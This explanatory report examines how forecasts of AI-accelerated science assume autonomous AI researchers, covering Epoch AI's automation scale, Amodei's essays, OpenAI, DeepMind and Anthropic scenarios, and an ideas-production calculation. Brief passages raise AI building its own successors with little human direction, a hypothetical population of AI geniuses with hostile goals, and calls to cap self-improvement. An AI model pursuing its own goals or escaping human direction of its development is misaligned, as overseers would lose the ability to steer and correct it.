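# Autonomy assumptions in forecasts of AI-accelerated science

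## What do forecasts of AI-accelerated science claim, and what counts as autonomy?

Forecasts of AI-accelerated science predict that artificial intelligence will make science and technology advance much faster than they do now. The simplest claim is that decades of progress will arrive within a few years. Some forecasters have in mind science as a whole, including medicine and physics, while others mean AI research first, because they expect better AI to then speed up everything else. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, cites economic models of AI research in which AI agents (AI systems with tools for acting, such as running code) take over the work and make many years of progress, at the current rate, in months.

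The size of such a claim is its speedup, the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that one calendar year brings. Thirty years of progress in three calendar years is a speedup of ten. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, a speedup of about two. Outsiders cannot fully check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

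Speedup measures progress, while research input is the effective amount of research work that goes in. More input doesn't always bring a proportional speedup, since a team that doubles its work on a drug will not halve the wait for a three-year clinical trial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the two, listing agent use and researchers' time under "inputs" and code and experiments under "outputs". *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* ranks AI systems by how much they speed up research labor alone, because the progress that labor produces also depends on outside limits such as the supply of computing power.

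Most forecasts of fast progress assume a very large number of AI researchers working autonomously, as in the "country of geniuses" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on who chooses the problems, plans the work, runs it and judges the results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research in much the same way, into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. They write that automation can mean anything from using AI to generate hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers that do every stage. A forecast that mentions only "AI doing research" could mean either.

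### Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a more exact approach in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), published in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They objected that forecasters extrapolate what is easy to measure, such as computing power, and then guess how much of it amounts to an automated researcher. The title refers to O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything they do. The three researchers instead listed more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much they think current AI automates it. They sorted the tasks into six groups, which Envisioning's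 *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

The "Run" group includes monitoring a training run, catching problems and fixing them. For example, a researcher might leave a model training overnight, find in the morning that its error rate has shot up instead of falling steadily, and want to know why.

At level 0 AI adds nothing. The researcher reads the logs, remembers similar failures, makes a guess, changes one setting and tries again.

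Level 1 is "marginal". The researcher asks a chatbot to explain an obscure warning or list common causes, and perhaps to polish the write-up. This is convenient, but the researcher still does the same job in the same way, which distinguishes level 1 from the higher levels in the rubric.

At level 2, AI "assists". It writes a script that plots the error rate against everything else the run recorded, and the plot shows that the trouble began when a particular data file loaded. This may save the researcher an afternoon, but they still have to think of making the plot, check the script and draw the conclusion.

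At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. The researcher suspects that either the data file or a setting that controls how sharply the model adjusts after each batch of examples is at fault, and tells the AI. The AI builds the tests, repeats a shortened run once with the file removed and once with the setting lowered, and reports the results. It has done most of the work, measured in hours of labor, but the researcher decided what to test and in what order, and decides when the evidence is good enough.

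At level 4, the AI "leads". The researcher makes a single request, to find out why last night's run failed and fix it. The AI lists possible causes, tests the most likely, rules out those that fail, and returns with a diagnosis and a proposed repair. The researcher checks in occasionally, perhaps to say that the hardware is fine and not worth more time, and approves the repair before the run restarts.

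Level 5 is "autonomous", meaning the AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. The AI is already in charge of the run, so it detects the rise at two in the morning, stops the training, finds and removes the bad file, and restarts. The researcher may read about it in a log the next day.

Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective. Epoch AI notes on another copy of the post that the newsletter presents its authors' views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole. Denain, Kwon and Ho concede that the list describes research as humans now do it. AI systems might not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human workflow, which the list would miss. Anthropic nonetheless adopted the scale's levels within three months, using them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to track automation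 in its own research.

A further difficulty for forecasts of science is that the scale rates tasks one at a time, but a research project involves more than its individual tasks. AI could reach level 4 on all sixty tasks while a person still decided each day which one to do next.

### Where a tool ends and a researcher begins

A human-directed AI tool does work that a person has specified and will check, while the person chooses the question and the next step. An autonomous AI researcher takes a broad goal, plans and carries out the research over days or longer, and decides the next steps itself. The difference is who decides what to do next, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of such decisions.

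On this test, levels 1 to 3 are all human-directed tools, even where AI does most of the labor, and level 5 on a whole project is an autonomous researcher. Level 4 can be either, depending on how large the request is. In the failed-run example, the level 4 system is still a tool because a person picked the question, the job takes hours, and the person decides what to do with the answer. If the same system were given two weeks and told to make the next model cheaper to train, it might still count as level 4 under the rubric, since somebody supervises and approves the output. But the AI would be choosing which experiments to run and which ideas to abandon, which would make it an autonomous researcher with a supervisor. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, places the step from "collaborates" to "leads" at a similar point, where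 AI begins to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

A researcher can be autonomous in this sense even if someone else checks the work at the end, as with a doctoral student who needs a supervisor's signature. A technician who works through a list of assays is not autonomous, however skilled.

The size of the expected gain also does not show whether a forecast assumes autonomy. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which humans keep control of the direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The scenario is the company's projection, not a measurement, but it does not require the AI to choose its own problems.

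*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides early evidence on how close AI is to doing research autonomously. It tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used a single target paper, so the result applies to only one kind of project.

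### Capability, autonomy and agency

How capable a system is, how long it works unsupervised and whether it has goals of its own are separate matters, but much writing about AI conflates them.

The best-known measure of AI capability, METR's "time horizon", measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though it is easily mistaken for how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human expert five hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most research. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

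People can leave an AI to work alone for far less time than its time horizon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. Even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes, at a time when METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic rightly warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because a more capable model may finish sooner and so appear less autonomous. The trend is more informative. The longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic infers that users were coming to trust the agent with more, and that models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

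Autonomy is partly something people decide. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They show how five designs would handle the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, using an agent whose model, tools and capability stay the same. In the least autonomous design, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. In a more autonomous one, the agent drafts a plan and consults the user about it, and at the next level it only seeks approval for certain actions. In the most autonomous, it delivers a finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly proposes governing agents so that an assessment of what an agent can do informs how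 much autonomy it may have but does not determine it.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues suggest a better test: let the agent try a task alone, add human help step by step until it succeeds, and record how much help it needed. For research, this would probably show that capability and autonomy are only partly independent. A developer can closely supervise a very capable system, but a weak one left alone for a week with an open scientific problem will produce nothing useful.

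Agency is harder to define. Feng and colleagues say a system has agency if it can form an intention to act and carry it out, and they link agency to the tools the system has. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has a web browser and many other tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. They deliberately use "intention" broadly, and it would cover an agent that does only what it was told. Requiring a system to have its own goals is stricter, and an AI doing research could work for weeks on a goal a person gave it without meeting that requirement.

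A system can therefore be highly capable but low on both of the other counts. For example, a model could predict how a molecule will behave in the body better than any chemist, yet do nothing except answer chemists' questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors have proposed building roughly this kind of AI, which they call Scientist AI.

### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

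Whether science could speed up without people also depends on whether AI is, in economic terms, a substitute for human research work or a complement to it. AI is a substitute if it can replace that work, as a chess program can replace a human player, and a complement if its value depends on human work alongside it, as a tractor needs a driver.

The distinction is easy to miss when AI contributes a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that modern farming would lose well over 90% of its output without machines and 100% without people. These losses add up to far more than 100% because each input needs the other. Similarly, AI could write nearly all the code in a laboratory and still complement human researchers.

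Cotra judges a field's autonomy by imagining its human researchers removed. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI alone could make any progress, however slow. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when progress would be faster without the people, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes the AI play worse. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy and that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but would not have been very surprised to be wrong. This is hard to check because no company would hand its research to AI that was barely adequate.

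Testing autonomy by removing the humans can also give a very different answer from averaging ratings on Epoch AI's scale. If AI leads on 59 of 60 tasks but cannot do the last one at all, the average is high, yet output without people may still be zero. The last task is then a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because nobody can speed it up or replace it. According to The Decoder, human code review became a milder bottleneck at Anthropic as AI came to write most of the company's code.

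## How much autonomy do AI developers assume?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the most detailed forecast published by an AI company or its leaders, and the clearest about autonomy. It predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI", a particular kind of system that he thought could exist as early as 2026. Other developers have since given larger figures, but most say much less about who or what would do the research.

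### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei defines powerful AI by six properties. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet, and through these it can order materials or direct experiments. It does tasks that take hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when needed, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do.

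One million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 10 to 100 million people. But Amodei forecasts only about a tenfold speedup in progress (50 years in 5, or 100 in 10), or between 5 and 20 times if the ends of his two ranges are paired the other way. He therefore expects research input to grow much more than the pace of progress.

The six properties describe an AI that works like an employee, carrying out tasks an employer assigns. On Epoch AI's scale this would be level 4 or 5, depending on how often the AI came back with questions. Amodei assumes more autonomy in biology, where he imagines "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do". It would invent new methods and design and run experiments, either through lab robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. This is his reply to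 the many biologists who doubt that AI will transform their field because it can analyze data but cannot produce more or better data. He repeats that he does not mean merely a tool for analyzing data, which he thinks is the most common misunderstanding of his view.

Amodei describes an autonomous AI researcher. People still work in the laboratory, but they take instructions from the AI. He doesn't say whether people would at least choose which diseases to work on.

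### The argument for a tenfold rate of discovery

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring living things or intervening in them, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that with many more talented and creative researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

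Amodei concludes that hundreds more discoveries like CRISPR gene editing could be made by scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know. He argues that a tiny number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck or long rounds of trial and error. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. And most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

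Some of this evidence has other explanations. Scientists who succeed once get money, staff and attention, which help them succeed again. Looking back for discoveries that could have come sooner also leaves out promising ideas that failed. Biologists worked out that CRISPR was an immune system only in the mid-2000s, once they had enough viral DNA sequences to compare it with. Part of the 25-year delay therefore came from a shortage of data, which Amodei himself lists among the things that more intelligence may not fix.

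The tenfold estimate also depends on how much of biology follows from the big discoveries. If they accounted for half of progress and came ten times as fast, while the other half continued at its old rate, the total speedup would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Amodei estimates a tenfold speedup because he thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries.

If Amodei is right about what holds discovery back, then autonomy matters a great deal to his forecast. Researchers were choosing a direction when they saw that a bacterial defense could edit genes, or backed mRNA when colleagues would not, and a human-directed tool leaves such choices to people. A tool could still help, for example by pointing out neglected connections to any biologist who asked. Amodei's main proof of principle, AlphaFold, is a tool. It predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators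 a Nobel Prize, but it does not decide which proteins are worth studying. Amodei concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

### What limits the geniuses

Amodei thinks it is wrong to expect superior intelligence to solve everything within days, and equally wrong to expect it to add very little. He borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return to an input, and asks how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else the task needs. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back even a country of geniuses:

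- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not change that.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
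- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical-trial rules and people's habits slow things down, sometimes for good reason. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

He expects most of these limits to loosen over time but never disappear. For instance, AI might develop tests on cells that replace some animal experiments, or help improve the clinical-trial system.

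These limits explain why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, although the average speedup is at least 100 in both cases. Some delays cannot be shortened. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of animal experiments, one after another, and each takes four months. No number of researchers could finish in under 20 months, but a thousand such projects could run side by side and all finish in that time. None would be done after one year. Parallel work can therefore add up to a huge total over a decade, even though delays take up nearly all of a single year.

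Clinical trials seem to be the obvious objection. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish and many go through trials at once, a decade leaves room for several attempts. This assumes that AI mostly finds drugs with large effects, and Amodei has no direct evidence for that.

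Amodei's five limits do not include the hours a supervisor spends reading results and deciding what to try next. The "constraints from humans" on his list are laws and institutions. He has no need to count supervision time, because he defines powerful AI as managing its own work. With a human-directed tool, that time could be the tightest limit of all.

### What changed in the 2026 essay

In January 2026, Amodei turned from the benefits of powerful AI to its risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated the six properties almost word for word and broadened his forecast from biology to "a century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". The economic part looks a little generous given his suggestion that output might grow by 10% to 20% a year. A century of growth at 2% a year multiplies an economy about sevenfold, while a decade multiplies it about sixfold at 20%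 a year and only 2.6-fold at 10%.

Amodei also gave a size for the country of geniuses. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who appear around 2027 and take ten mental steps for every one that other people take. The figures are part of a thought experiment about national security, and he does not use them to calculate a speedup. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei strongly believed such a country would exist within a year or two. In the essay he is more careful, giving a "decent chance" that it will exist in one to two years and a very strong chance that it will exist in the next few.

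The larger change is in Amodei's view of AI that builds AI. In 2024 he wrote in a footnote that this would probably happen but would matter less than people imagine, because other factors would come to limit scientific progress. By 2026 it was one of his main reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that in perhaps one to two years one generation of AI could build the next autonomously. He answers people who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy by saying that slow adoption only delays its effects.

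He now also lists autonomy as the first danger, asking what would happen if the 50 million geniuses had hostile goals. But he also considers a country of "mercenaries" who follow whatever instructions they get and who would, in his account, be just as capable. The forecast therefore depends on AI that can run research by itself, but not on AI with goals of its own.

### Altman's century to a millennium in a year

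In December 2026, reporters said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that research done with AI might advance by a century, or even a millennium, in a single year (EconoTimes, *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, 2026). Amodei doubted the low end of that range. In Altman's account, groups of up to 10,000 AI agents would work on hard problems at the same time. He named computing power as the bottleneck and said that new data centers could ease it. He described a separate limit in institutions, which may not absorb advances as fast as machines produce them. A promising drug that AI found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval.

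Altman's own words, on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast episode released on December 6, were more tentative. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the conversation, one of the hosts raises the idea of fitting a thousand years of invention into a single year. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes part of Altman's answer. Altman said it is hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people could do things: "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". This sounds more like uncertainty than a forecast, and he gave no argument comparable to Amodei's for any particular number.

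When the hosts asked about biology and medicine in 2027, Altman said he expected big progress but did not know how much the need for data from the physical world, the point that most worries Amodei, would slow it. Experts had given him very different predictions. Much of the conversation was about mathematics, which does not require waiting for cells to grow, and this may explain some of the difference between his view and Amodei's.

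Altman also left the division of labor unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, quotes him saying that "you can use these models" with a lot of computing power and some kind of data loop to invent things that were impossible before, perhaps even space elevators. A person inventing something this way could be using the model as a tool, but nobody could direct a team of 10,000 agents step by step. Giving each agent just one minute of human attention a day would take 21 people eight hours. Sanders reports that Altman pointed to startups in which two or three founders rely on a huge fleet of agents. Founders in that position must leave nearly every small decision to the AI.

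However, Altman called for shared limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and for a cap on how much smarter than people it may become, so that people can still understand and predict what is happening. He said he was not highly confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. Either limit would presumably reduce the speedup, but he did not say by how much.

### OpenAI's dates and Google DeepMind's hopes

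OpenAI's research goals give more detail about autonomy than Altman's interview does. In October 2025, Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might totally fail to meet these goals. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, described the automated researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously.

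The two job titles roughly separate a tool from a researcher. An intern works on a question somebody else chose and hands the results back for checking, while a researcher who delivers whole projects also decides what to do next. OpenAI gave itself 18 months to get from the first to the second. It gave no speedup estimate for either goal, and both concern AI research, not science in general.

OpenAI's target date for the intern has passed. Altman's announcement gave no test for what would count as one, so outsiders have no agreed way to judge whether OpenAI succeeded. The 2028 goal is still ahead, but Altman has become more cautious about automated research. In the December interview, he said that agreeing on limits mattered more than making sure everybody can use new models before companies use them for automated research.

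Google DeepMind's best-known forecasts, from its co-founder Demis Hassabis, are less precise. In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end disease within about a decade and could cut drug design time from years to months or even weeks. Later that year he told the *Guardian* that the effect of AI could be ten times as big as that of the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times as fast. These figures are hard to turn into a speedup for science because drug design is one stage in developing a medicine, and the Industrial Revolution changed the whole economy.

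Hassabis told *60 Minutes* that AI systems did not yet have the imagination to ask new scientific questions, but that within five to ten years they might both pose an important problem and solve it. He hoped disease could be ended in about the same period, but didn't say whether that would require AI that asks its own questions or whether biologists with better tools could be enough.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

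Anthropic has also published a forecast in which people stay in charge and the gains are still enormous. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), describes three possible futures for AI development.

In one scenario Anthropic describes, AI models stop improving, perhaps because more computing power and data don't produce the judgment of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Existing AI would still spread, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving yet.

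In another, AI does most of the work of AI development, while people still set the research directions and judge the results. This is the scenario mentioned earlier, in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 to 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence, mostly measurements of its own staff and models, points toward this future.

In the last scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace of AI development then depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient ways to train and run models. People shift to overseeing and checking the work. Anthropic expects the skills of such systems to carry over to other sciences. It also expects slow steps to remain, because more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

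In the scenario where people stay in charge, Anthropic assumes that its model Claude never learns to judge which problems are worth pursuing. It argues that setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so each person can direct far more work than before by concentrating on that and leaving the rest to Claude.

The size of the gain depends on what share of the labor is direction. If direction takes 5% of the labor, people who do nothing else can steer 20 times as much work. At 1% they can steer 100 times as much, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000. To do the work of 100,000, direction would have to shrink to 0.1%, or one hour of human attention for about six months of a researcher's full-time work. At that level, people would be approving whole projects and Claude would be deciding nearly every next step. The upper end of the scenario therefore probably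 describes autonomous researchers with human supervisors, even though people still nominally set the direction.

The figures also measure work, which is an input to research, and Anthropic does not convert them into years of progress. It warns that speeding up one part of a process often just moves the bottleneck. Its staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

It is also unclear how well the argument would transfer to biology. Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI can do much of that under human direction. Amodei argues nearly the opposite about biology, where he thinks more than half of progress comes from about one inventive discovery a year. Both could be right, in which case keeping people in charge of direction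 would slow biology much more than it would slow AI research.

None of these developers rated their forecasts on Epoch AI's scale, so the levels in the table are estimates based on how they describe the work. "Unstated" marks what they left out.

| Forecast | Autonomy level | Copies and speed | Who picks problems | Who runs experiments | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 4 to 5, for days or weeks at a time | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | AI, acting as a lab head; who sets the overall goals is unstated | AI, through robots or people it instructs | About 10 in biology and neuroscience |
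| Amodei, January 2026 | 4 to 5, same definition | 50 million in a thought experiment, taking ten steps for each human step | Unstated | AI, through equipment or people it instructs | About 10 in science and the economy |
| Altman, December 2026, as EconoTimes reported it | Unstated | Teams of up to 10,000; number of teams and speed unstated | Unstated | Unstated | 100 to 1,000 |
| OpenAI's research intern, goal for September 2026 | Unstated; the title suggests 3 to 4 | Unstated | Unstated; the title suggests people | Unstated | Unstated |
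| OpenAI's automated researcher, goal for March 2028 | 4 to 5 on larger projects | Unstated | Unstated | AI | Unstated |
| Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 2025 | Unstated | Unstated | People now; perhaps AI within 5 to 10 years | Unstated | Drug design in months or weeks instead of years; no figure for science |
| Anthropic, trend stalls | 3 to 4, as today | Many agents per employee; number and speed unstated | People | Mostly AI | Unstated; 10 times the work per person |
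| Anthropic, people keep setting direction | 3 to 4; higher at the upper end | Unstated | People | Mostly AI | Unstated; 100 to 1,000 times the work per person |
| Anthropic, AI builds its successors | 5 | Unstated; computing power sets the limit | AI | AI | Unstated |

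## How do independent forecasters get from many AI researchers to decades of progress?

Amodei and the other developers mostly state a speedup and argue for it in words. Forecasters outside the AI companies have tried to calculate one, usually with an equation that economists use to relate research to technological progress. The most complete example is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

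### The ideas equation

Economists call the equation an ideas production function:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort, and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β account for the diminishing returns to extra research.

λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make technology grow twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 3/4, because people who work at the same time often repeat each other's work. A hundred times as many researchers would then speed up growth only about 32 times.

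β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 2.4, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated from data for 1930 to 2015. Over roughly that period the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold, yet technology grew no faster. With these values, once technology has doubled, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

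The number of researchers must therefore keep rising just to hold progress steady. In a steady state, the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of researchers, divided by β. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers grows 4% a year, so technology grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. They measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. One "year of progress" in their forecast means a 1.25% gain in this measure, and a century of progress multiplies it by about 3.5.

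### From fivefold growth to 300 years

The forecast starts when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. For the following decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse choose a conservative scenario in which electricity shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI does not speed up its own development. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade. They estimated that actual growth was at least 25-fold a year when they wrote the paper.

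In the first year, research effort is five times its starting level. Because 5^0.75 is about 3.3, technology grows 3.3 times as fast as usual, or 4.2%. In the second year, effort is 25 times its starting level, which would give growth of 14%. But technology is already 4% better, so ideas are slightly harder to find and growth is 12.7%. Repeating this for ten years gives:

| Year | Research effort (start = 1) | Technology (start = 1) | Years of ordinary progress so far |
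|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.17 | 13 |
| 3 | 125 | 1.55 | 35 |
| 4 | 625 | 2.4 | 70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.9 | 110 |
| 10 | about 10 million | 49 | 313 |

By about the sixth year, the extra effort and the rising difficulty balance. Technology then grows by about 65% a year, so each calendar year brings about 40 years of ordinary progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the final level to 50 times the starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. If effort rises smoothly through each year instead of jumping at the start, technology improves 33-fold, equivalent to about 280 years.

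This is a speedup of about 30 from ten million times the research input, so extra researchers already count for much less than the original ones in the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take far less growth in research effort, about 600-fold, or roughly a doubling every year.

### Where the calculation assumes autonomy

MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point where AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. Tools directed by humans could reach parity. If AI tools made each of the world's roughly ten million researchers twice as productive, AI would contribute as much as ten million extra researchers.

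If AI were only a tool, it could not keep up with the growth that comes next, because its users would run out of time. Growing fivefold a year for ten years turns the equivalent of 10 million researchers into the equivalent of about 100 trillion. Human researchers, growing at 4% a year, would number about 15 million. Each would have to direct the work of the equivalent of more than six million researchers, with about one second a year to spend on each one. The 100 trillion measures output, and some of it would come from smarter AI instead of more copies, but smarter AI would not give people more time to decide what to ask it.

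The calculation therefore depends on AI researchers being autonomous. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this assumption explicit, writing that AI effort can "straightforwardly substitute" for human effort. R is then a single total of human and AI effort, and the human share soon becomes too small to matter. If R could grow only as fast as people's capacity to direct the work, the same equation would give a far smaller speedup.

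They also explain why ordinary tools do not cause this kind of growth, using the example of the Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful office photocopier. It saved researchers trips to the library and must have helped Xerox's own engineers design better photocopiers. But the gain happened once and the feedback died out almost immediately, because people still did the research.

### Experiments and equipment

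Research also needs laboratories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, as Amodei does, that slow experiments and scarce equipment will hold back progress.

In one footnote, they split research effort into thinking, weighted 0.7, and physical labor and equipment, weighted 0.3. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labor. If the physical part did not grow at all while thinking still grew fivefold a year, the decade would bring 170 to 190 years of progress instead of about 300. But this formula lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment without limit, though at a worsening rate. Models in which the scarcest input sets a ceiling give much lower figures.

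In another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a calculation less favorable to their case. They assume that AI researchers first do the work that can proceed in parallel and are eventually left with little to do but wait for results. The growth rate of technology then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so multiplying effort by ten million raises growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. Growth would reach that rate only at the end of the decade, and the decade as a whole would bring about 70 years of progress. The calculation also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

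They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because they are forecasting an average across all fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance far enough to bring the average to a century. But the average is a weak guide to what people would notice, since a century of progress mostly in mathematics would be very different from the cures that Amodei expects. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, which complicates any average.

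Independent forecasters also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment. It could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments, reanalyze old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. People who now do other work could move into running experiments, perhaps managed by AI scientists, as Amodei imagines.

They think a century of progress requires about 1,000 times the starting research effort, and they raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They do not derive this factor of ten. They then say that their conservative scenario supplies ten billion times the starting effort, but their table gives ten million. The scenario therefore exceeds the requirement by a factor of about a thousand, not a million.

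### AI that speeds up AI research

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario does not require AI to improve itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine what would happen if AI did improve itself. The paper is only partly independent of the developers, since Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among its authors, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

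The forecasters estimate the size of the workforce from computing power. OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per attempt of up to eight hours, which the forecasters treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The true figure could be about ten times higher or lower, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Amodei's figure of 50 million geniuses falls within the forecasters' range.

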